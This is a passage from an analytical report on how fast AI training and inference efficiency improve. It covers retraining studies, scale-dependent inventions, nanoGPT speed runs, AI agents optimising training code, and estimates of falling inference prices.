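Gundlach and colleagues extended their results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the compute of a notable model in 2023. Moving from the LSTM to a Transformer sized by Kaplan's rule gives a 352-fold gain. The Chinchilla correction multiplies that by 3.7, and the changes that don't depend on scale multiply it by another 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Most of the 2.6 comes from the factor of 2 they assumed for mixture of experts.

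Because the gains multiply, the study divides the credit using logarithms. The LSTM-to-Transformer change accounts for 72% of the logarithm of the total gain and the Chinchilla correction for 16%, which together make 88%. The remaining 12% does not depend on scale. According to *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, the study's first version extended the curves further, to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, and put the two changes' combined share at 91%.

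The total gain of 3,360-fold is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000-fold, and it averages 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. In training runs of 10^16 FLOP, the same inventions might have produced only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would bring in ten years.

### Progress after invention has stopped

Suppose researchers invent a training method that needs a tenth of the old method's compute in a run of 10^20 FLOP and a hundredth in a run of 10^24 FLOP, with the advantage growing smoothly in between. Nobody invents a better method afterwards, but developers make their training runs ten times larger every year.

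| Year | Training run, FLOP | FLOP the old method would need | Gain over the old method | Gain over the method of year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^20 | 10^21 | 10× | 1× |
| 1 | 10^21 | 1.8 × 10^22 | 18× | 1× |
| 2 | 10^22 | 3.2 × 10^23 | 32× | 1× |
| 3 | 10^23 | 5.6 × 10^24 | 56× | 1× |
| 4 | 10^24 | 10^26 | 100× | 1× |

Someone who compares each year's model with the old method will find that efficiency grew 78% a year, even though all the inventing happened in year 0. If developers had stopped adding compute after year 2, they would have kept the gain of 32 but measured no further progress.

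The same thing happens with real designs. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with increasing compute, assuming no further inventions. The models' efficiency rises about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but doesn't rise at all compared with ordinary Transformers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a similar example. Ho and colleagues' fitted equation cannot separate this effect from invention, because it attributes any improvement its fixed exponents don't explain to the passage of time, and the compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold every year.

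### How far the extrapolation holds

The experiments were small, taking three days on eight V100s, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2017. Training a 29-million-parameter Transformer on the study's 40 tokens per parameter takes about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so the extrapolation to 2023 covers nearly five orders of magnitude of compute. Epoch AI calls an extrapolation this long heroic and notes that the dependence on scale could itself change at larger scales.

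Small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimated gain when the curves are extrapolated this far. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by changing the gap between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents by 25% in either direction. When they kept the curves fixed to the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they left the coefficient k unchanged, which also alters the predicted loss within the measured range, the total ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case, so this conclusion is much firmer than the estimated total of 3,360.

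The comparison may also have understated what LSTMs can do. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and nobody has made a comparable effort for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each design and checked that a second layer made the LSTM worse, but they concede that better settings might narrow the gap or even change the slope. The passages were also only 128 tokens long, and the LSTM's training corrections were carried back over only 32 tokens at a time, which may have kept it from learning longer connections. However, an earlier study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol also found a steeper curve for Transformers than for LSTMs.

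Networks that read text in order do not have to improve more slowly than Transformers. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary Transformers with the xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM, by training 672 models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters, using between 2.8 × 10^18 and 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The xLSTM reached a lower loss for the same compute across the whole range. Some of the team work at NXAI, which develops the xLSTM, and they did not compare it with mixture-of-experts models. The historical comparison still holds, because the xLSTM did not exist in 2017. But the result suggests that the large gain came from replacing one particular recurrent design, and that attention was not the only way to get it.

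### Data and newer methods

Gundlach and colleagues cover inventions only up to 2023, and they left data out of the total of 3,360. Patel and Han (2026) filled part of this gap in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained models from seven published recipes, beginning with GPT-2, on seven public collections of text, all dating from 2019 to 2025. They used up to 10^19 FLOP and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold.

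Changing the training recipe and the data together gave a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years, less than the 44 times that multiplying the two separate gains would give. This is probably the most direct measurement of what public inventions achieve with a fixed amount of training compute, though only at a small scale. Patel and Han suspect that the gain from data is smaller in large models, which have spare capacity for mediocre text. They also think many recipe changes mainly made large training runs possible, a benefit that a test with small models doesn't measure.

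The gain from mixture of experts may depend on scale more than Gundlach and colleagues assumed. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group and found that the advantage over ordinary designs grows with compute. They predicted a gain of more than 7 times at 10^22 FLOP. To test this, they trained a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion parameters per token and an ordinary model with 6.1 billion on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model did slightly better with about a seventh of the compute. This confirms the size of the gain at one scale, but the evidence that the gain grows comes from smaller models. Replacing Gundlach and colleagues' assumed factor of 2 with 7, and counting it as scale-dependent, raises the total to about 11,800 and the scale-dependent share to 97%. However, part of the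 sevenfold gain comes from refinements made after 2023.

Other improvements fade as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimisers and found that the best one's speedup over AdamW fell to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), some optimisers lost their advantage in larger models while others, such as MARS, kept it. The benefit of strict data filtering can also fade as training runs get longer. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), which studied models trained on captioned images, found that keeping only the top 10–20% of the data worked best in short runs. In longer runs, the model saw the same examples too often, and looser filtering did better.

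Sanderson and colleagues tried to sort innovations into compute-dependent and compute-independent ones. They trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Two less resource-intensive forms of attention, which they had classed as compute-dependent, were only 0.67 and 0.52 times as efficient as the baseline in the smaller model. In the larger one, these figures rose to 0.93 and 0.96. That fits the classification, but neither method beat the baseline, so the expected benefit at scale remains a projection. Three improvements that they had classed as compute-independent gave a combined gain of 3.5 times in the smaller model but only 1.8 times in the larger. The experiment cannot establish a trend for either group, because it used only two model sizes and stopped training long before the models had finished improving. It does suggest that scale dependence is a matter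 of degree, and that an innovation's benefit can shrink as well as grow with scale.

Nobody has measured how the gain from two important kinds of progress changes with scale. The first is methods that let models handle very long texts. The study by Gundlach and colleagues leaves these out, and tests on 128 tokens could not detect their benefit anyway. The second is post-training, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) that the gain from reinforcement learning probably depends on scale, since a model must succeed at least occasionally before there is anything to strengthen. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share of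 compute to devote to reinforcement learning grew with the total compute budget, which hints at the same conclusion.

### If the supply of compute froze

These results lower the rate of progress one can infer from the past for a developer with a fixed stock of chips. Using figures from the study's first version, Forethought calculates that efficiency grew 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 with training runs growing as they actually did, but would have grown only 155-fold if runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. That lengthens the doubling time from about 7 months to about 13. Even the slower rate depends mostly on the arrival of the Transformer. Patel and Han's retraining experiments begin after that arrival, and their rate of 1.57 times a year means a doubling about every 18 months.

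But a freeze would stop only the gains from moving up in scale. A new scale-dependent invention would still give its full benefit on the existing stock, and the benefit would be greater on a larger stock. On the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, a developer who switched from the methods of 2012 to those of 2023 would gain about 20-fold in runs of 10^16 FLOP and 3,360-fold in runs of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, without new chips.

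Finding such inventions is harder than using them. A method that will matter at full scale may look unremarkable or even harmful in a small test. The hypothetical developer with 100,000 chips can use 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, enough for about 27,000 runs of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP each. That is plenty to spot another invention like the Transformer, whose advantage was already visible in far smaller runs. But if an invention's advantage appeared only near 10^26 FLOP, the developer could run just three tests.

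Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, is more optimistic about small experiments. He catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated that researchers could have developed half of them with no more compute than GPT-2's training took, or on eight H100 chips. His count treats all innovations alike, so if a few supply most of the gain, the half that could have been developed within these limits could account for much less than half of the progress.

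Forethought adds that past progress might understate what a large fixed stock of chips could yield. If each level of compute makes new inventions worthwhile, a developer whose stock has grown quickly may have many left to find at its present scale. No one knows how many. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, suspects that powerful ones are hard to find, or researchers would already have found them. He also observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Methods that depend on scale explain that poorly, and he thinks better data is the likelier cause.

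## How much faster the same hardware can be made to train

Retraining experiments test methods that researchers have already published, while speed-run competitions test how much faster people can make one task when they try. In these competitions the task and the machine stay the same, so any time saved comes from software.

### The nanoGPT speed runs

In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a copy of the smallest GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, in 45 minutes on eight H100 chips. In *Modded-NanoGPT*, Jordan (2024) challenged others to reach the same loss, 3.28 on a collection of web text called FineWeb, in less time on the same kind of machine. Competitors may change the network, the optimiser and the code, but not the stream of training text. Because results vary by chance, they must submit enough runs to show that the average loss meets the target.

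| Date | Training time | Speedup over the first run | Latest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 min | 1× | Karpathy's original code |
| June 2024 | 31.4 min | 1.4× | Rotary positional encoding and a better learning rate |
| October 2024 | 24.9 min | 1.8× | A new optimiser, Muon |
| October 2024 | 15.2 min | 3.0× | Several changes to the architecture, including the activation function |
| November 2024 | 8.2 min | 5.5× | Extra connections that skip over layers, among other changes |
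| November 2024 | 5.0 min | 8.9× | FlexAttention, a new tool for computing attention efficiently |
| January 2025 | 3.0 min | 15× | A package of small changes to attention and the optimiser |
| March 2026 | 1.43 min | 31× | The 77th record |
| June 2026 | 1.29 min | 35× | An entry from Recursive, a group that uses AI to improve AI |

Wang (2026) reported the June 2026 record of 77.34 seconds. Progress was uneven. Competitors made training 15 times faster in the first eight months, but only another 2.3 times faster in the next 17, or about 1.8 times a year. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes until July 2025, then began to fall again.

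METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, attributes much of the early speedup to competitors catching up with published research. With help from an AI model, it sorted the first 77 records by where their ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from papers and software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, and adaptations of existing ideas made it another 3.0 times faster. Ideas that competitors invented for the speed run, including Muon, made it only another 1.6 times faster.

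The contest therefore shows what a fixed machine can do when its users can borrow other people's research, including research from companies with far more chips. The factor of 1.6 is closer to what the competitors could have found on their own, though they had little reason to reinvent what they could borrow.

Most of the saving came from doing less arithmetic. By early 2025, the record run needed 0.73 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, about 14 times fewer, and took about a fifteenth of the time. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a 2026 essay from the team behind the retraining study, estimates that all other savings, such as keeping the chips busier, contributed a factor of only about 1.1 between 2024 and 2026. This is probably a net figure, because two changes together sped up training by more than that. Spreading the optimiser's calculations over all eight chips made training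 16% faster, and a new version of the PyTorch library added another 9%, so other changes presumably used the chips less well. Karpathy's original code was also well optimised, which left little room for gains of this kind.

Software can produce large gains in other small models too. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* (Öztürk, Pfefferle and Hutter, 2026) describes a contest to train a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The best entry cut training time on a single Nvidia L40S chip from the original code's 74 minutes to 55 seconds, an 81-fold speedup. Using fewer training datasets contributed a factor of 22.

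### GPT-2 for a six-hundredth of the cost

Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's estimate that OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train the largest GPT-2 in 2019, using 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week. By January 2026, Karpathy's nanochat, a project for training small chatbots cheaply, could train a model that scored higher than GPT-2 on CORE, a set of 22 tests. Training took three hours on eight H100s and cost about $73. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 2.5 each year.

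Part of that saving came from better chips. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes roughly estimates how much.

| Source of the saving | Factor | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 6× | Computation per dollar grew about 30% a year |
| Learning algorithms | 5× | Better architectures, optimisers and settings |
| Code optimisation | 2.5× | Faster execution of the same arithmetic |
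| Data | 8× | A curated educational collection instead of web pages linked from Reddit |

These factors multiply to 600 because Byrnes chose them to show that his general view of progress could account for the total. He did not measure them separately and says he did not check the details. Only the hardware factor comes from a measured trend.

His split implies a 100-fold gain excluding hardware, or about 1.9 times a year. Learning algorithms and code alone account for a 12.5-fold gain, or 1.4 times a year. But the hardware factor is uncertain. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* compares the chips' rental prices and peak speeds and finds an improvement of about 11-fold between 2019 and 2024, which would leave only a 55-fold gain for software and data.

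Other estimates are higher. For the small GPT-2, the same essay estimates a gain of around 300-fold since 2019, including gains from better data and better ways of using it. METR cites Parker Whitfill's estimate of a 707-fold speedup on fixed hardware. Over seven years, a 55-fold gain works out to 1.8-fold a year and a 707-fold gain to 2.6-fold, so the yearly rates differ much less than the totals. All of these estimates are for matching the performance of a 2019 model, and some of the gain from data may be specific to the tests.

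### What AI systems achieve at this work

AI systems now do some of this optimisation themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test that the company gives to each new version of its model Claude. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times, but gives no figure for what people could achieve in a week or a month.

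Google DeepMind reported a much smaller gain in 2025 from AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose programs and automatic tests select the best ones. AlphaEvolve sped up a routine used to train Google's Gemini models, which cut their training time by about 1%.

The two results are compatible because the possible speedup depends on how good the code already is. A program that uses only 1% of a chip's capacity could become 52 times faster and still leave almost half the capacity idle. A program already using 40% could become at most 2.5 times faster, as calculated earlier. Anthropic warns that its result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that readers should not take it for a real-world training speedup. Companies have much stronger reasons to tune the code for their largest training runs than for a small test.

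The gain also depends on how much of the work the improvement affects. If one routine takes 5% of a training run's time, doubling its speed shortens the run by 2.5%, and even an instantaneous version would save only 5%. This is an example of Amdahl's law. A 1% saving can still be valuable on a large run. In the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, it would have freed about 28,000 chip-hours.

The nanoGPT speed run is a test between these extremes, because people have already tuned its code many times. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tested whether AI agents, given the code for one record, could reproduce the improvement that led to the next. The agents struggled across the 19 tasks, even with detailed hints. But by March 2026, the official history credited four new records to AI agents and their human partners. METR judged that none of the four ideas was deep, though one agent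 found that a setting had not been taking effect in the compiled code for months without anyone noticing.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a larger effort on a version of the contest that counts training steps and allows changes only to the optimiser and a few other settings. Over two weeks, agents using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 carried out about 10,000 runs. They lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, a saving of 2%, mostly by tuning and combining known methods. The work used about 14,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H200s. If the 2% saving carried over to a large model, a training run would have to exceed 700,000 chip-hours to save more chip time than the work used.

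In a second study, METR (2026) compared what it costs agents and people to make progress. From interviews with two frequent contributors, it estimated that a further 1% speedup takes a person about 16 hours, worth roughly $2,500. It then had six AI models try to improve on a record of 85.56 seconds. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up when retested. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but METR estimated that people became cheaper than the models once the budget passed a threshold of at most about $3,000, which corresponds to a speedup of just over 1%.

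METR's estimate of the human cost is very uncertain, and its agents probably wasted computation. Experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs. A developer with a fixed stock of chips would have to take the computation for such experiments from other uses.

### How far faster code can go

Byrnes argues that code optimisation cannot produce endless exponential growth, because a chip cannot be busy more than 100% of the time and a number cannot take up less than one bit. He guesses that optimisation might make a careless first version run 20 times faster, and that after many months of work the code might still be made another 3 times faster.

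The second limit is precision. Developers can represent a network's numbers with fewer bits, which lets suitable chips process more of them per second but makes the calculations less exact. Suppose a training run uses 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation, and that halving the number of bits always doubles the speed. Going from 16 bits to 1 would make the run 16 times faster. Perfect utilisation would add a factor of 2.5, for a total of 40. At the historical rate of about 2.7 times a year, a developer would use up this gain in less than four years.

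The practical ceiling is lower because training can fail if the numbers become too imprecise, and a chip gains speed only from number formats that its circuits support. One person who replied to Byrnes notes that an Nvidia chip from 2018 gets little benefit from 8-bit numbers. A developer with a fixed stock can't get support for shorter formats by buying new chips.

Another reply, which its author wrote largely with an AI model, lists reported utilisation figures for large language models, including 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022, 55% for a system called MegaScale in 2024 and 39% for Meta's Llama 4 in 2025. Engineers may have made progress even though these figures do not rise steadily. As developers connect more and faster chips, communication between them takes up more time, and engineers have to improve the code just to keep utilisation from falling. A developer who stopped adding chips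 could put that effort into raising utilisation instead.

These ceilings do not apply to better learning algorithms. Byrnes estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He allows a factor of up to 3 for mixture of experts, less than 1.5 for five other changes in the retraining study, and 2 for newer tricks the study did not cover. His estimate leaves out reinforcement learning and methods for handling long texts, two potentially important sources of progress that he does not quantify.

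### Amodei's compute multipliers

Dario Amodei of Anthropic guesses that the pace is faster, a factor of about 4 a year. That would amount to a 64-fold gain over three years, compared with about 7-fold at the factor of 1.9 a year in Byrnes's split of nanochat. In the 2025 essay that Byrnes quotes, Amodei calls an improvement that makes training cheaper a "compute multiplier". With a multiplier of 2, a company can get for $5 million a result that used to cost $10 million. He writes that leading companies regularly find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and very occasionally 10.

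Byrnes finds the guess implausible, because a fourfold gain every year for seven years would be about 16,000-fold. He suspects that some of the multipliers count the same progress twice. In his example, a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, buys more chips and sees utilisation fall to 40%. Its engineers then restore it to 60%. Someone could call this a compute multiplier of 1.5, but multiplying that by the growth in the number of chips would overstate the company's progress, because utilisation has only returned to its original level. A company would also double-count if it adapted its code to a new chip's shorter number format and credited the same gain to both software and hardware.

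Some replies weaken this argument. One reader points out that Amodei was guessing the current rate, not claiming that progress had been that fast for seven years. Byrnes concedes the point about wording but doubts that progress is much faster now than in 2020, when more easy improvements remained. A possible counterargument is that the number of researchers has grown and that AI may be helping them. Another reader assumed that compute multipliers include better data, which would make a figure of 4 easier to believe. Byrnes doubts that they do, because Amodei's examples concern architecture and running models efficiently.

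Outsiders can't check how much double counting the figure contains, and it is unclear from Amodei's wording whether it includes better chips. Just before giving the number, he says an earlier estimate of 1.68 times a year had left out "efficiency and hardware". If the new figure includes hardware that improves by 30% a year, the rest is about 3 times a year. A developer with a fixed stock would also miss any part of the fourfold gain that came from restoring utilisation after buying more chips.

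### From small models to frontier runs

Some speed-run methods do work in much larger models. The Chinese developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted Muon. Jordan also enlarged the October 2024 version of the speed-run model from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The enlarged model matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, and cost $233 to train, about 2.5 times less than the $576 for Karpathy's replication. The same version trained the small model roughly 3.5 times faster than the original code. These two gains were measured on different tests, but they are consistent with the finding in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* that gains are similar at both sizes and slightly larger in the small model.

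A model of 1.5 billion parameters is still tiny by frontier standards. The early 2025 speed-run record took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, while the hypothetical developer with 100,000 chips could use 3.5 × 10^26 in one 100-day run, about 700 million times as much. Jordan concedes that some of the methods are unlikely to scale, especially those that impose extra structure on the network. Other gains come from settings that suit one size of model. In the earlier optimiser comparisons, some advantages also shrank as models grew, so a method's use in large models does not show that it keeps its full benefit there.

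Speed runs can also miss gains that appear only in larger runs. None of the nanoGPT records clearly depends on scale, whereas the retraining study found that the most important historical inventions did. Competitors have no reason to submit a method that helps only large models, because it would not lower their time on this task.

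## How fast the cost of running a model falls

Speed runs and retraining experiments measure the chip time needed to train a model. Running the trained model also takes chip time, and the less it takes, the more automated researchers can work at once on a fixed stock of chips. Tadepalli compares gains in inference efficiency to growth in the population of these researchers.

Companies seldom publish how much computation their models use, so most estimates start from the prices they charge. Roughly,

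price of a task = tokens × chip time per token × price of chip time × markup

where chip time means time on one fixed type of chip. Cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins lower the last two terms, but they don't help a developer get more work from chips it already owns. Only the first two terms matter to that developer, and they have to be separated from the rest.

### What open-weight prices show

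Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) attempted this separation in *The Price of Progress* using open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. (Gundlach also led the main retraining study.) Many companies can offer the same open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the chips, whereas the owner of a closed model may cut its price just because a rival has appeared.

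They collected archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025, and multiplied each model's lowest price by the number of tokens it used on a benchmark. Because this gives the cost of the whole test, a model with cheap tokens but very long answers does not look cheap. They then fitted the equation

ln(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(s / (1 − s)) + β₂ × t

where s is the score as a fraction and t is the date in years. At an unchanged score, cost falls each year by a factor of e^(−β₂). The main analysis leaves out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost.

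On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the cost for open-weight models fell 4.6-fold a year. Dividing by 1.43 to remove the effect of cheaper hardware leaves 3.2-fold, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, the result was 3.3-fold (1.4 to 7.9). The factor of 1.43 assumes that hardware costs fall by 30% a year, but the title of the Epoch AI analysis that Gundlach and colleagues cite for it gives a 30% rise in performance per dollar, which is a factor of 1.3. Using 1.3 would raise the GPQA figure to 3.5, a small change compared with the width of the interval.

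The choice of models matters much more. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, the GPQA figure dropped to 0.85, meaning no gain (interval 0.4 to 1.7), and the AIME figure to 1.9. They suggest that many developers were optimising for other things, such as speed. The threefold gain therefore applies to the cheapest models that reach a given score, which a developer short of chips would look for, rather than to the typical open-weight model.

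Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured energy use and found that efficiency rose 3.1-fold between 2023 and 2025 after controlling for hardware, which is only about 1.8-fold a year.

### Steeper and slower estimates

Other estimates of the fall in prices range from less than twofold to several hundredfold a year. In 2025, Epoch AI tracked the price of the cheapest model that scored above each of several levels on six benchmarks. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Microsoft's small model Phi 4 cost $0.12 and scored higher on GPQA Diamond. The fitted price of GPT-4's level of performance on that benchmark fell 40-fold a year. Across all the levels, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. With only the data since January 2024, the median was 200-fold.

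These are falls in the price customers paid, so they include the effects of cheaper hardware and any cuts in margins. Some of the fitted lines may also be based on as few as four prices. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower figures to a later period, more models and the longer answers of recent systems. Longer answers explain little here, since Epoch AI left out reasoning models and found similar trends when it counted tokens. The largest gap was between a 200-fold annual fall in the cost of the whole test and a 400-fold fall in the price per token.

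Epoch AI has since published lower figures. Its *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) puts the fall very roughly at a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and says the earlier analysis was probably unusually vulnerable to models trained towards the benchmarks. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave a factor of 13 a year.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a far slower decline. The study combines 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale built from benchmark scores. It estimates how much more a more capable model costs at any one time, and uses this to calculate the price per token at constant capability. That price fell about 40% a year, a factor of 1.7, from January 2025 to July 2026, though it did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. The average posted price rose slightly over the full period, so the whole decline came from new models that offered more capability for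 similar money.

The results differ partly because Zhu's index covers the whole market, while the other studies follow the cheapest models. But even in Zhu's data, the cheapest models above two fixed levels of capability became only 1.6 and 2.3 times cheaper a year. The result also depends on the capability scale. Without six benchmarks that may have leaked into training data, the main estimate drops to 1.4-fold, and its interval includes the possibility of no decline.

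| Estimate | What became cheaper | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, open-weight models | Running GPQA Diamond at a given score, net of cheaper hardware | 3.2× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, all models | The same, including cheaper hardware | 5.3× |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Tokens from the cheapest model above a given score | 9–900×, median 50× |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reaching a given level of performance | 13× |
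| Zhu | Tokens at constant capability, whole market | 1.7× (1.1–2.4×) |

For automated research, the cost of a completed task matters more than the cost of a token. The first version of Zhu's paper, from August 2026, included a result for cost per task, which Zhu withdrew in November. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to assume that each model had used the same number of tokens in every earlier month. The main series covers only March to July 2026 and shows a fall of 38% a year, with an interval from a fall of 77% to a rise of 86%. Zhu says the data cannot test Epoch AI's 13-fold figure because they include only 14 of the 87 models behind it.

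### How inference gets cheaper

An ordinary "dense" model performs about two FLOP per parameter to write one token. The chip must also fetch those parameters from memory, which usually takes much longer than the arithmetic when the chip serves a single user. A developer can therefore save chip time by reducing the arithmetic or the fetching, or by sharing the fetching among users.

**Distillation** replaces the model with a smaller one trained on its answers and reasoning. A model with 40 billion parameters needs a tenth of the arithmetic and memory traffic of one with 400 billion. The developer can repeat the process whenever it has a better model to distil, though probably not indefinitely. Epoch AI expects that below some size a model cannot have strong general abilities, however well it is distilled. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks,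 so some of the measured fall in cost may not carry over to research.

**Mixture-of-experts routing** saves arithmetic because a router picks only a few of the model's many small subnetworks for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token. The saving at equal quality is less than tenfold, because a dense model with 30 billion parameters would normally be better. The chips must still hold all the parameters in memory, and the routing adds communication between chips. Gundlach and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models offered the best value at moderate and high scores, while dense models were cheapest at the lowest scores, perhaps because each subnetwork needs a certain minimum size. The mixture-of-experts models were often newer, so other improvements may explain part of their advantage. Switching from a dense design is a one-time gain,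 although developers can keep making their models sparser.

**Lower precision** reduces memory traffic. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts it to a quarter. This can help even on chips without circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, because they can convert the numbers to higher precision after fetching them. The remaining gain is small, since going from 4 bits to 1 would save at most another factor of four, and models usually get worse well before that. In 2024 the investment firm a16z already considered rapid further progress less certain here than in other areas.

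**Batching** lets many requests share each fetch of a model's parameters. Suppose a chip takes 10 milliseconds to fetch the parameters and 0.1 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token. With one user, it generates about 100 tokens a second. With 50 users, each fetch serves 50 tokens, so the chip generates about 5,000 a second, assuming it can fetch and calculate at the same time. Beyond about 100 users, the arithmetic takes longer than the fetching, and larger batches don't increase the speed further. Memory also limits the batch size, because each request has to store its own intermediate results. Paged attention stores these in small blocks, which wastes less memory and leaves room for more requests.

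**Caching** keeps the intermediate results for text the model has already read. It is especially useful for agents, which reread the same instructions and files at each step. In the coding runs of *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), text read from the cache made up 90–94% of all tokens but only 27–38% of the bill, because each cached token cost about a tenth as much as a fresh one. Without this discount, the bills would have been roughly 3.4 to 4.4 times as high. List prices are only a rough guide to chip time, but caching probably saves a substantial amount of it, although a developer can make that saving only once.

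**Speculative decoding** uses a small model to guess the next few tokens. The large model then checks all the guesses in one pass and keeps those before the first mistake. If it accepts three on average, it fetches its parameters once for every three tokens instead of once per token. The text is as good as if the large model had written every token itself. But the large model also does arithmetic on guesses it rejects, so the method saves little or nothing in a large batch, where arithmetic is already the bottleneck. Its gain therefore cannot simply be multiplied by the gain from batching.

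The gains from batching, caching and speculative decoding eventually run out, as do those from faster training code. A company that already uses all three well has little more to gain from them, however fast prices have fallen over the past few years.

A model can also learn to reach the answer in fewer tokens. Epoch AI reports that in April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold. The higher price may reflect a larger model, in which case chip time also fell by much less than the 8.6-fold drop in tokens.

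### More tokens per task

Developers have spent much of this saving on longer reasoning. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even though the price per token generally fell. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly higher score takes a hundred times as many, that score costs ten times as much as the previous best.

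They also estimated how fast scores would have risen at a constant cost. Progress on GPQA Diamond was about half as fast. On AIME it was only about 15% slower, possibly because reinforcement learning had improved mathematical ability without directly raising the cost of inference.

On fixed chips, a model that uses ten times as much chip time per task can work on only a tenth as many tasks at once. The total work done stays the same if each task is also ten times larger. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that tasks have mostly grown in step with the chip time they use. It estimates that frontier models cost roughly 3% as much as a person on tasks of the length they complete half the time, and that this share has not risen as the tasks have grown longer. But chips became cheaper over the same years, so if the dollar cost per hour of human work stayed level, the computation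 used for it probably increased, unless profit margins grew. For a developer that cannot buy cheaper chips, that increase would reduce the total work its chips could do.

### If training compute stops growing

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes proposes that distillation is the main explanation for the threefold yearly gain. As developers trained ever larger and better models, their small models improved too, and reached scores that had previously required a big one. If he is right, much of the growth in inference efficiency depended on growth in training compute. A project with a frozen stock could still distil its best existing model, and might save a lot by doing so. But once the student had learned most of what it could, the project would need a better teacher, which it could get only through better training methods. (If rivals were still buying chips, it might learn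 from their models instead, for as long as it had access to them.)

The price data are consistent with this explanation. In the highest band of GPQA scores, the cost fell 31-fold a year, and in the lowest band only 1.7-fold, or about 1.2-fold after the same correction for hardware. Small models may be catching up quickly with abilities that large models have only just acquired, while the cost of older abilities has little room left to fall. Gundlach and colleagues mention both distillation and mixture-of-experts designs as possible causes of the pattern, and prices alone cannot show how much each contributed.

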